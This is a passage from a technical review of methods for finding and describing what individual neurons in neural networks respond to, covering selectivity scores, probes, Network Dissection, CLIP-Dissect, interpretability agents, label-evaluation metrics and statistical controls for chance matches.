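I(a, b) = the sum, over all combinations of a and b, of p(a, b) × ln [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

If activation and label are unrelated, p(a, b) equals p(a) p(b) and their mutual information is 0. Any consistent relation raises it, including one in which the neuron is inactive for the class, which is one reason researchers use it alongside simpler indices. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) scored neurons in image models by (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂), where μ₁ is the average activation for the neuron's strongest class and μ₂ is the average for all others. A neuron with a little information about every class scores low on this index, so the paper repeated its experiments with mutual information.

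Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, built two measures on it for TabPFN, a general-purpose model that makes predictions from tables. The tables described emergency patients and the concepts were diagnostic codes. Their "neurons" were the 192 outputs of each of the model's 12 layers, 2,304 in all, and so coordinates of the running list rather than hidden units. For a neuron and a concept, they defined:

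- saliency = −ln(the share of neurons with at least as much mutual information with the concept)
- selectivity = the neuron's saliency for the concept, divided by the sum of its saliencies for all concepts

Saliency in this form is only a ranking, so the top neuron for a concept always gets −ln(1/2,304) = 7.74, even if its mutual information is tiny. For one of the four prediction tasks, the pair of neuron and concept with the best balance of saliency and selectivity had this maximum saliency and a selectivity of 0.30, but its p-value was 1.00, no better than chance.

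The follow-up paper *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) fixed this by using the mutual information itself, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as the saliency. Selectivity is still a share, so it depends on the length of the list. A neuron that responds equally to everything has a selectivity of 0.042 on a list of 24 broad diagnostic groups and 0.003 on a list of 354 detailed codes. Selectivity values from different lists are therefore not comparable. A neuron's response to a concept missing from the list also can't lower its selectivity.

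### A classifier with only a few neurons

Detecting some classes may require more than one neuron. A linear probe has the same form as a linear head, but researchers train it on activations inside the network to test whether some property can be read from them. An ordinary probe uses every neuron in a layer, so it shows little about which neurons carry the information. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses sparse probes, which give nonzero weight to at most k neurons.

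Choosing the k neurons is the hard part, because a layer of 3,072 neurons contains about 4.8 billion groups of three. The team first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between inputs with and without the property. For small k, an optimisation method could then find the provably best group among those. For larger k, they trained a probe on many neurons, kept the ones with the largest weights, retrained on those, and repeated the process with progressively smaller groups. With k = 1, the result is a single neuron and a threshold.

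They ran this for over 100 properties in seven language models and measured each probe's precision and recall on new data. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that have the property, and recall is the share of inputs with the property that the probe flags. Together, these measures can suggest what a neuron responds to. One neuron had high recall but low precision for passive verbs, and on inspection it fired on all of them and also on neighbouring prepositions. Another had high precision but low recall for verbs in general. It fired on many verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones.

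As with average precision, the result depends heavily on the negative examples. If a dataset for "is a politician" contains only names, a neuron that responds to political topics in general will look like a politician neuron. If the negatives are random words, even a neuron that responds to people in general will look like one. Gurnee and colleagues also found a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers almost perfectly. When they counted its activations, more than half were on section headings. The negatives included so many other words that the headings had barely affected the score.

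Sparse probes are poor at finding all the neurons that respond to a class. If two neurons carry the same information, the probe needs only one and may leave out the other. This may be why sparse probes missed the most selective neuron-concept pairs in TabPFN when Knauer and colleagues compared probing with a search through every pair.

### When scores disagree about a neuron

A neuron that fires only for dogs doesn't necessarily fire for most dogs. The example below uses four made-up neurons, tested on equal numbers of clips from four classes. To keep the arithmetic simple, the mutual information is between the label "dog" and whether the neuron fires.

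| Neuron | Fires for dogs | Fires for each other class | Entropy (low = specific) | Distance from average rate | Mutual information | Precision for dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 5% | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 80% |
| B | 10% | 0% | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 100% |
| C | 95% | 40% | 1.30 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 44% |
| D | 0% | 60% | 1.10 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0% |

Entropy ranks B first, even though B fires for only one dog in ten. The plain firing rate ranks C first, even though most of the clips that activate C don't contain dogs. The distance from the average rate doesn't distinguish A from C. Mutual information ranks D first, although D never fires for dogs, because a clip is more likely to contain a dog when D doesn't fire. Each ranking is correct for what it measures. Precision and entropy are useful for learning what it means when a neuron fires, and recall is useful for finding a neuron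 that fires for nearly all dogs.

A few researchers combine scores. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) ranks neurons for each emotion in four ways, merges the rankings, and calls the disagreement between them "informative rather than a defect". The comparison of language neurons in Llama 3.1 8B somewhat supports this approach. Replacing the activations of the 989 neurons on both lists with their average for other languages harmed almost only the intended language. The effect was less selective for neurons on only one list.

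### Cut-offs that always find something

A rule that keeps the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy always returns some, even if the network has learned nothing. If we filled a copy of M2D with random weights and applied only this cut, we would still get about 369 "specific" neurons. Any rule that takes the top 50 or the top 0.5% has the same problem, including the one Zhao and colleagues used. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) ranks neurons by average precision but then keeps a set of the top-ranked ones for each concept, so it too returns neurons however low their precision is. The researcher chooses how many neurons such a method finds, so that number can't show that the network has learned the class.

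One control is to shuffle the labels. Knauer and colleagues randomly reassigned the patients' diagnoses many times, keeping each patient's set of codes together, and recomputed every score. They counted a real score as significant only if the shuffled data seldom matched it, after correcting for the huge number of pairs tested. Fewer than 1% of TabPFN's neurons had significant scores for both saliency and selectivity. Shuffling also shows why scores for rarely active neurons can mislead. A neuron that fires for a single clip has an entropy of 0 however the labels are arranged, so its perfect score isn't evidence that it responds to a particular class.

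Passing this test shows that a neuron's activity is related to the class, but not that training created the relation. A neuron with random weights still responds to a mixture of the input's properties, and among thousands of such neurons, some will respond differently to dogs and rain. In simulations of randomly connected brain-like networks, *Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity and predict decoding properties* (2019) found that between 14% and 82% of the cells passed a shuffled-label test.

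An untrained model with the same design serves as the control. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, gave the image network AlexNet random weights and showed it faces, scrambled faces and other objects, matched for brightness and contrast. In the last convolutional layer, an average of about 250 of 43,264 units responded significantly more to faces, counting each position in a channel's map as a separate unit. At their significance level, chance would produce about 43 at most. The units also preferred faces in new sets of pictures. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) reports a similar baseline for language models. The top-ranked expert neurons of a randomly initialised model were concentrated in the first layer, where the only available cue was the words shared by sentences about the same concept.

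To use an untrained model as a control, researchers have to apply the trained model's cut-off value, such as an entropy below 0.72 or an AP above 0.9, to both models and count how many neurons pass in each. Applying the lowest-1% rule to each model separately would select the same number of neurons by construction. Kawamura and colleagues compared M2D with a network trained on labelled sounds, and compared switching off M2D's class-specific neurons with switching off random ones, but neither comparison shows how many class-specific neurons M2D would have had before training.

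Fedzechkina and colleagues came closer to this kind of control by using models saved at different stages of training. They measured how much the expert sets of two concepts overlapped and compared this with how similar people judged the concepts to be. At the end of training, the correlation was between 0.70 and 0.79, depending on model size. After a single training step, when the weights were still almost random, it was not statistically significant.

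## How do you find out what a given neuron responds to?

The scores in the last section can compare how any one of M2D's 36,864 neurons responds to labelled sounds, such as dogs, coughs and rain. But the neuron may respond to something nobody labelled, such as the hiss of a cheap microphone. Other methods start from the neuron and search for a description of whatever activates it.

### Inputs that activate the neuron most

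The simplest method is to run a large collection of inputs through the encoder, sort them by the neuron's activation, and look at the top 15 or 20. The inputs don't need labels. For images, researchers often add a heatmap that shows where in each picture the neuron is active. This helps distinguish a neuron for dogs from a neuron for dog collars, since their top images could be very similar.

The images that activate a neuron most usually have several things in common. If the top 20 all show dogs on grass, the neuron might respond to dogs, to grass, or only to the two together. The top 20 of 50,000 images are also only 0.04% of the collection, so you learn little from them about what activates the neuron moderately. And if the collection has no pictures of bagpipes, a neuron that responds to bagpipes will seem to respond to something else.

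Researchers can instead synthesise an image for the neuron. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, trace this idea to a 2009 paper by Dumitru Erhan, which defined the image to look for as

x* = the image x that maximises h(x), among all images with ‖x‖ = ρ

Here h(x) is the neuron's activation, and the condition ‖x‖ = ρ fixes the overall size of the pixel values. Without it, more extreme pixel values alone could often raise the activation. The search starts from a random image, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the activation, adjusts all the pixels slightly to increase it, and repeats. In a network that reads handwritten digits, this produced lines and curves for neurons in early layers and entire digits for neurons in late layers. Goh and colleagues used a later version of the technique on CLIP.

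Synthesis needs the network's weights but no collection of images. It also helps show whether a neuron that responds to photos of dogs on grass is responding to the dogs or the grass, because grass should appear in the synthesised image only if it increases the activation. However, someone still has to interpret the image, which can look strange. The technique is harder to use on text, because a word can't be changed by a small amount.

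### Network Dissection

Network Dissection replaces the person's judgement with a measurement. Bau and colleagues first combined several image collections into one, called Broden, in which people had marked the pixels that belong to each object, part or material. (Labels for textures and scenes apply to whole images, and a program added the colours.) A pixel can have several labels. A black pixel on a cat's front leg, for example, counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". The method then treats each neuron (here, a channel) as follows:

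1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the neuron's activation map.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the neuron's activations exceed, counting every location in every image.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the pixels that reach the threshold. These pixels form the active region.
4. Compare the active region with the labelled region for each of 1,197 concepts, using a score called intersection over union (IoU):

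   IoU = pixels in both regions / pixels in at least one of the regions

5. Give the neuron the label of the concept with the highest IoU, as long as it is above 0.04.

For example, suppose a neuron's active region in one picture is 1,000 pixels, the region labelled "river" is 800 pixels, and the two share 300. Together they cover 1,000 + 800 − 300 = 1,500 pixels, so the IoU is 300/1,500 = 0.20, five times the cut-off. In practice, the method adds up both counts over the whole dataset before dividing, so a single picture has little influence.

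The 0.5% threshold keeps many scores low, so a cut-off of 0.04 is less lenient than it sounds. If a concept covers 10% of all pixels, a neuron whose active region lies entirely inside it gets an IoU of only about 0.5/10 = 0.05. If the concept covers more than 12.5% of the pixels, a neuron can hardly reach 0.04. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs changed the number of labelled neurons in each network but not how the networks ranked.

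The main drawback of this method is that it needs labelled images. Feucht and Bau describe a later version in which a segmentation model (a network that predicts what each pixel shows) supplies the regions, and the active region is the top 1% of activations instead of the top 0.5%. The list of concepts is still fixed in advance. Bau and colleagues warned that a neuron will score badly if it responds to something Broden doesn't include, even if people would recognise it immediately. This seems to have happened often in the first layer of AlexNet, where Broden had too few simple colours and textures to describe most of the neurons that people could interpret.

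### Combining concepts with AND, OR and NOT

A neuron can also respond to several concepts on the list, or to only some cases of one. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) describes each neuron with a logical formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", and scores the formula by IoU. In the example above, suppose a "lake" region of 500 pixels shares 400 with the active region and doesn't overlap "river". The formula "river OR lake" then covers 1,300 pixels and shares 700 with the active region, so its IoU is 700/1,600 = 0.44, compared with 0.20 for "river" alone.

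There are far too many formulas to test each one. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) estimates that trying them all would take 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations in Mu and Andreas's setting. Mu and Andreas instead used beam search, which extends each of the ten best formulas found so far with one more concept, keeps the ten best results, and repeats. This can miss the best formula if the shorter formulas leading to it score poorly.

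Mu and Andreas applied this to 512 neurons in a network that recognises scenes. Network Dissection had labelled one of them "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula raised this to 0.17 by adding pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and others, and excluding football fields. The neuron apparently responds to most kinds of sports field. Across all 512 neurons, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. Some of the increase is automatic, because a search that allows longer formulas can still return a short one, so it should never do worse.

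A formula doesn't show whether its concepts belong together. Mu and Andreas looked through 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. The pictures showed that one neuron responds to vertical rails. Broden has no label for these, so the neuron's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which looks random.

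The method also works on text. In a model that decides whether one sentence contradicts another, the concepts were words, parts of speech and the amount of overlap between the two sentences. One neuron tended to be active when the first sentence contained "man" and the second didn't.

These formulas describe only a neuron's highest activations, so *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) divides the activations into several ranges and searches for a formula for each. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses a model instead of people to mark the regions, so users can add a concept without labelling any images.

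### Matching neurons to words with CLIP

CLIP can score how well any word fits any image, so it can do much of the work of the human labels. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, use it in three steps:

1. Encode a set of unlabelled images and a list of words with CLIP, and take the dot product of each image's encoding with each word's. The result is a table with a row for each image and a column for each word.
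2. Run the same images through the network under study and record the neuron's average activation on each one.
3. Label the neuron with the word whose column best matches its activations.

The measure of "best matches" makes a big difference. One of the measures they tested is

log p(word | B) − λ log p(word)

where B is the set of images that activate the neuron most. The first term is high if the word fits all of these images. The second, whose weight is λ, penalises words that fit the top images of most other neurons too, as "photo" might. The final version gives the top 100 images slightly different weights and ignores the rest. On output neurons, whose correct labels are simply the names of the classes, it chose the right name 95.0% of the time, against 15.9% for ordinary cosine similarity.

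CLIP-Dissect labelled five layers of an image network in under four minutes, using a list of 20,000 common English words. Network Dissection took more than four hours on the same hardware, and compositional explanations took more than 14 hours.

CLIP-Dissect can label neurons with things that aren't in the images, because CLIP's scores also reflect partial resemblance. Oikarinen and Weng tested it with a collection that had no pictures of dogs, and it still gave 46 of 118 dog-breed neurons the correct breed. It also labeled two heron neurons correctly, for example, using pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs.

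The method ignores where in the image a neuron is active, which makes simple local patterns harder to identify. It also depends on what CLIP can recognise, so Oikarinen and Weng caution that it may not work for specialised networks, such as ones that classify astronomical images.

Step 3 always returns a result, as a top-1% cut-off does. *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues, 2025) used CLIP-Dissect with 30,427 words on a model trained on recordings from one infant's head camera. Slightly less than half of the object classes in the test set had at least one neuron with the correct name. The figure was about 28% for a copy of the network with random weights, so more than half of the trained model's coverage could have occurred without training.

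### Descriptions from a language model

Single words can't describe every neuron. MILAN, a method from 2022, writes phrases for new neurons using a captioning model trained on people's descriptions of other neurons' top images. According to Oikarinen and Weng, these phrases were sometimes very accurate but often too general.

General-purpose language models made it possible to skip the special training. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. According to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), Bills's team ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, they showed GPT-4 the 20 texts that activated it most, with its activation on each token, and GPT-4 wrote a short description. Most of these descriptions scored poorly when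 the team checked them, and *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among those with the highest confidence.

A description based on 20 top texts has the same weaknesses as a person's impression of 20 top images. It also covers only the neuron's input, not its effect on the model. OpenAI's summary of the project, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The description would be the same whether the neuron causes the model to start the next word with a capital letter or helps it count sentences.

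Researchers still use this approach with newer models. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) showed each neuron's top 20 pictures, with heatmaps, to a model that accepts images. It asked the model to describe a single visual feature that explained all 20, or to say why there wasn't one.

### Agents that test their own descriptions

OpenAI found that GPT-4's descriptions of neurons scored higher when GPT-4 suggested possible counterexamples and then revised each description based on how the neuron responded to them. Research agents extend this idea by using a language model that can run experiments and decide what to do next from the results. If a neuron's top images all show dogs on grass, an agent can generate images of a dog on a sofa and an empty lawn, then measure the neuron's response to each.

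In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) built MAIA, an early agent of this kind, and tested it on neurons in CLIP and two other image networks. MAIA writes short programs that retrieve the 15 images that most activate the neuron, generate new images from text, or edit existing ones, for instance by adding antelope horns to a horse. It can also use a second copy of the language model, without access to the earlier experiments, to describe the results. This was meant to reduce confirmation bias, but people still had to check for it and for conclusions drawn from too few images.

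MAIA was also unreliable in practice. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), about 30 neurons had no description after the first run, and some other models couldn't run MAIA because they failed to write working code. Versions of it are still in use. The one in *AnyBottle* (2026) works with smaller models and must reach a conclusion after 25 rounds.

Newer agents have stricter procedures for revising a description. Most of those for language models study learned features rather than neurons. A learned feature is an item in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, a second model that rewrites a network's activations as a few active items. Like a neuron, it has one activation per token, so the same tests apply. The agents differ in detail, but they usually work like this:

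1. Look at the inputs with the highest activations and write one or more possible descriptions.
2. For each description, write new inputs that should activate the feature if the description is right. Some agents also write similar inputs that should not.
3. Run them through the network and record the activations.
4. Keep, change or drop each description, and repeat.

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts with four descriptions per feature. One feature had already been described as responding to English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE's agent found that "won't" and "don't" had no effect and narrowed the description to "can't". Another feature was described as responding to locks in computer code, which stop two processes from changing the same data at once. The agent confirmed this in several programming languages and found that the feature did not respond to "He turned the lock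 on the door."

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that tests its conclusion again before it stops. The agent studies a model's score for a class, but researchers could use the same procedure on a neuron. When it concluded that one model recognised teddy bears better in educational settings, it generated pictures of teddy bears with and without such settings. The scores didn't support this conclusion, so the agent concluded instead that the model recognised teddy bears better when children were playing with them. The agent also found that a version of CLIP recognises teachers partly by their classrooms.

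*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) uses an agent to test each description of a feature on 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched texts that should not. One feature's original description was about technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that the feature responded mainly to informal French. If two different descriptions do about equally well, the agent reports both and flags the feature as polysemantic. The paper also applies its system to ordinary MLP neurons in a transformer with most of its weights set to zero.

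It is less clear how much the revisions help on average. With the two stronger language models that Marin-Llobet and Ferrando tried, a revised description ranked first for 79% and 83% of features. But each original description competed against up to four revised ones, and with four, a revised one would come first 80% of the time even if all five were equally good. Han and colleagues provide better evidence. In all 12 layers they tested, texts written from their agent's descriptions activated the features more reliably than texts written from one-shot descriptions, although the researchers sampled only ten features per layer.

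Letting the agent choose the experiments may matter less than having experimental results at all. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that designed its own experiments to describe components of language models larger than neurons, mostly attention heads. The agent did about as well as its underlying language model did when given the results of a standard set of experiments in a single request. Barez and colleagues add that activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, have not clearly improved such agents either.

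DAFI, one of the newest agents, describes both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the model's output. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, give the example of a feature that responds to "cat" and "kitten" and makes words like "cute" and "lovely" more likely. The two descriptions differed for 70.7% of the features for which DAFI had reliable descriptions of both kinds. DAFI can also work without a large collection of texts, by inserting every token in the model's vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token, and recording which ones activate the feature.

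DAFI uses about 758,000 tokens per feature. At that rate, describing as many features as the smaller BERT has neurons would take about 28 billion tokens. For a whole network, it may be more practical to start with a method that uses fewer tokens, then use the agents only on neurons that seem important.

### What each method can put into words

The methods differ in what they need and in the descriptions they can produce:

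| Method | What it needs | Possible descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Top-activating inputs | Unlabelled inputs | Anything the viewer notices |
| Synthesised images | The network's weights | Anything the viewer notices |
| Network Dissection | Images labelled pixel by pixel | One concept from a fixed list |
| Compositional explanations | Labelled images or texts | Formulas built from a fixed list |
| CLIP-Dissect | Unlabelled images, a word list and CLIP | One word from the list |
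| Language-model description | Unlabelled inputs and a describing model | Any phrase |
| Agent | A describing model and a way to test new inputs | Any phrase |

A method that picks labels from a fixed list can't identify a concept that isn't on the list, and its results often give no sign that anything is missing. For example, Network Dissection labelled the sports-field neuron as a bullring neuron, and the match passed its cut-off. A longer list would help in such cases, but no list of single words can express "responds to 'can't' but not to 'won't'".

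Fixed lists of concepts make neurons easier to compare than free-text descriptions do. If two networks each have a neuron labelled "river", both neurons passed the same test, which is why Bau and colleagues could count concepts across networks. With free text, one neuron might be described as "rivers" and another as "flowing water", and someone has to decide whether these mean the same thing. In their survey of concept descriptions, Feldhus and Kopf warn that free-text descriptions are often too broad and depend heavily on the prompt and the model that writes them.

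The model used to describe neurons can also introduce errors. CLIP is sensitive to writing in images, so CLIP-Dissect might name a neuron after the words on some signs when the neuron responds to the signs' shape. Of the 14 studies in Feldhus and Kopf's overview that used a language model to write descriptions, 10 used one of OpenAI's GPT models. If those models tend to overlook the same things, similar descriptions from different studies are weaker evidence than they seem.

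Agents can correct a wrong guess, but they test only the possibilities they generate. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando note that language models are worse at inventing useful tests for abstract or context-dependent features. If the neuron in the earlier cough example responds to the recorder's hum, an agent might test dry coughs, wet coughs and sneezes but never a silent recording from the same device.

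Some neurons may respond to things people have no word for, as OpenAI acknowledged in 2023. For those neurons, a set of example inputs may be more informative than any description.

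## How do you tell whether a neuron's label is right?

A label such as "dog" can be wrong in two ways. The neuron may fire when there is no dog, or it may not fire when there is one. A test that measures only one of these errors can give a bad label a perfect score, and several widely used tests have this problem.

### Two kinds of error

Suppose someone runs 10,000 sound clips through an encoder and listens to the 20 that activate a neuron most. All 20 contain dogs, so the neuron gets the label "dog". The full counts, made up for this example, look like this:

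| | Dog | No dog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 clips | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Neuron fires, but below the top 20 | 130 | 250 | 380 |
| Neuron doesn't fire | 50 | 9,550 | 9,600 |
| **Total** | **200** | **9,800** | **10,000** |

The neuron fires for 400 clips, but 250 of them have no dog. Someone who looks only at the top 20 clips won't see this. They also won't see the 50 clips with dogs that the neuron misses, because those clips never appear in a list of its highest activations.

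*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) connects these errors to labels that are too narrow or too broad. A polysemantic neuron might respond to both dogs and squeaky doors, in which case the label "dog" is too narrow because the neuron also fires when no dog is present. If a neuron responds only to flying birds, the label "bird" is too broad, since most pictures of perched birds won't activate it.

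### Predicting activations from the label

A correct label should help predict a neuron's activations on new inputs. In 2023, Bills and colleagues used this idea to check the labels GPT-4 wrote for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They gave a language model a label and a text, and it predicted the neuron's activation on each token. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. According to Feldhus and Kopf, only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or higher.

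A low score doesn't show what went wrong. The description may be false, the neuron may have no short description, or the predicting model may be bad at predicting. Feldhus and Kopf add that a high score may partly reflect the predicting model's skill at matching patterns. A simpler variant, detection, only requires a yes-or-no prediction for each text.

### Generating inputs from the label

For image models, researchers can turn the label into pictures. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, proposed the following test:

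1. Give the label to a text-to-image model and generate a set of pictures, such as 50 pictures of polka dots.
2. Record the neuron's average activation on each generated picture and on each of a large set of ordinary control photographs.
3. Compare the two sets of activations.

They made the comparison in two ways. The first, AUC (area under the curve), is the share of all pairs of one generated and one control picture in which the generated picture activates the neuron more. A useless label gets about 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The second is the mean activation difference:

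MAD = (mean on generated pictures − mean on control pictures) / standard deviation on control pictures

Output neurons can be used to test the method because their correct labels are the class names. Across four networks, the correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and randomly chosen labels had 0.44 to 0.49.

They then compared labelling methods on neurons in the second-to-last layer of six networks. CLIP-Dissect's labels had average AUCs of 0.78 to 0.95, and INVERT's had 0.73 to 0.96. INVERT uses AUC to pick the concept whose images a neuron's activations best separate from other images, so this measure may favour it. MILAN's labels averaged only 0.44 to 0.65, although some of them, such as "white areas" and "nothing", are hard to draw. In one network examined layer by layer, labels for neurons in earlier layers generally scored lower.

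*LINE* (2026), which introduces a newer labelling method, still uses this test. The test's main weakness is that the generated pictures show only what the label describes. If a neuron responds equally to dogs and cats, pictures of dogs will activate it strongly, and "dog" will look like a good label. The control photographs barely lower the score. If 1% of them show cats and the neuron doesn't respond to the rest, the AUC for "dog" is still about 0.995.

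### Which scores can detect a bad label?

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the problem with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A "pets" neuron fires for the first three. Four possible labels score as follows:

| Label | Share of firing pictures that fit the label | Share of fitting pictures that make the neuron fire | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
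| cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first measure can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and the second can't distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat". Only IoU (intersection over union, the score used in Network Dissection) singles out the correct label. The first two measures are the precision and recall from the earlier section on sparse probes, but Oikarinen and colleagues swap the names because they treat the label as a prediction of whether the neuron fires.

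They turned this example into two checks on any scoring method. Both start with a correct label and a list of which inputs fit it:

- **Missing labels.** Remove half of the fitting inputs from the list at random, which makes the label too narrow.
- **Extra labels.** Add random other inputs until the list is twice as long, which makes the label too broad.

A useful score should fall both times. The team tested 18 scores on neurons and similar units from image and language models, and also on simulated neurons that matched their labels perfectly. A score passed if it fell for more than 90% of neurons in every test. These are some of the average results for real models:

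| Score | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of firing inputs that fit the label | 98.7% | 0.0% | No |
| Share of fitting inputs that make the neuron fire | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |
| AUC, as in CoSy | 52.8% | 100.0% | No |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | No |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |
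| Correlation on all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |

Most of the failures happen because many neurons rarely fire and many concepts rarely appear. In the dog example, the label "dog" predicts whether the neuron fires with 97% accuracy. But a label that fits no clip would be 96% accurate, because the neuron doesn't fire for 9,600 of the 10,000 clips. F1 and IoU ignore the clips where the neuron doesn't fire and there is no dog, so the "dog" label gets only 0.50 on F1 and 0.33 on IoU.

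The results also affect how we should read older studies. Bills and colleagues measured correlation on a sample that was half top-activating texts and half random ones. Such a sample seldom includes the cases that would show that a label is too broad. In the dog example, 20 random clips would include one of the 50 missed dogs only about 10% of the time. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why later researchers found so many errors in descriptions that had scored very well.

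Average precision, which Suau and colleagues used to find expert neurons, passed the test on real models but failed on simulated neurons when exactly half of all inputs had the concept. In that case, doubling the list of inputs labeled as having the concept makes it include every input, so any ranking gets a perfect score.

In a second experiment, the team scored correct and incorrect labels for neurons whose function they knew, and measured how consistently each scoring method ranked the correct labels highest. Correlation across all inputs did best, at 0.88 out of 1, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87. The share of inputs activating the neuron that fit the label reached only 0.67. Cosine similarity has the drawback of being very sensitive to a neuron's average activation.

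Passing both checks is a minimum requirement. A score that passes both can still give misleading results if the test inputs are badly chosen, and the team recommends testing a label on data that weren't used to produce it.

### How many matches would occur by chance?

Searching many neurons for many concepts creates a different problem. Kawamura and colleagues examined the 36,864 neurons of the audio encoder M2D, and one of their datasets has 50 classes. Testing every neuron against every class would take

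36,864 × 50 = 1,843,200 tests

If each test has a 1% false-positive rate and no neuron is related to any class, about 18,400 neuron-class pairs will still pass on average, or 369 neurons per class. Correlations between neurons in the same network make the actual number less predictable but don't change the average. Kawamura and colleagues selected neurons with cut-offs rather than significance tests, so this isn't an estimate of their errors.

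In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it didn't correct for the number of regions tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeated the exercise with a version of BERT whose weights were random. It tested many directions in the network's layers for a correlation with whether each of 300 film reviews was positive, and some of the correlations were statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

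Researchers have several ways to correct for this:

- **Bonferroni correction.** Divide the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the risk of even one false match at 5% in the M2D example, each pair would need a p-value below 0.05 / 1,843,200, or about 0.000000027. This is very strict and will also reject many real matches.
- **Benjamini-Hochberg correction.** Limit the expected share of false matches instead. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k / 1,843,200, and accept everything up to that rank. If this accepts 20,000 pairs, the cut-off is about 0.0005, and on average no more than 5% of accepted pairs should be false.
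- **Shuffled labels.** Record the highest score that any pair reaches in each of many shuffles, and accept a real pair only if its score beats 95% of these maximums. This takes account of correlations between neurons automatically.
- **A randomised network.** Use an untrained network as the control, as in the face experiment with AlexNet.

Knauer and Rodner applied a Bonferroni correction to their search of TabPFN, the model that makes predictions from tables. They tested the best neuron-diagnosis pair for each of four prediction tasks, and only two pairs remained significant. In one, a neuron in the last layer responded to birth defects and chromosomal abnormalities, with a selectivity of 0.73. In the other, a neuron responded to transport accidents, with a selectivity of 0.62. The p-values assume that scores are independent across neurons and across diagnoses, which is doubtful because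 neurons in a layer share inputs and many diagnoses are related.

The first three corrections only rule out coincidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that some effects are large compared with chance but not compared with a randomised network, and calls these the harder cases. It also suggests re-randomising a single block of the network, or using partly trained versions, to find where and when an effect arises.

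### Labels that change with the dataset

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the ten sentences that most activated each of a random set of neurons. They used four collections of text: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia sentences, and online novels. Their "neurons" were the 768 final outputs for BERT's start marker, so they were coordinates of the running list rather than hidden units.

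Neuron 221's top Quora sentences were about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". Its top sentences in one of the Wikipedia collections described historical events and began with a date, and those in the novels were about people taking things out of pockets, coats or briefcases. Each list on its own would suggest a clear label, but the three labels have nothing in common. On average, the team found 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four collections.

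They also ran a control that few studies include. Two people looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were random or had ranked highest for a neuron or a random direction. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the sets of random sentences. So a clear pattern among a neuron's top sentences was no evidence that the neuron was more meaningful than a random direction.

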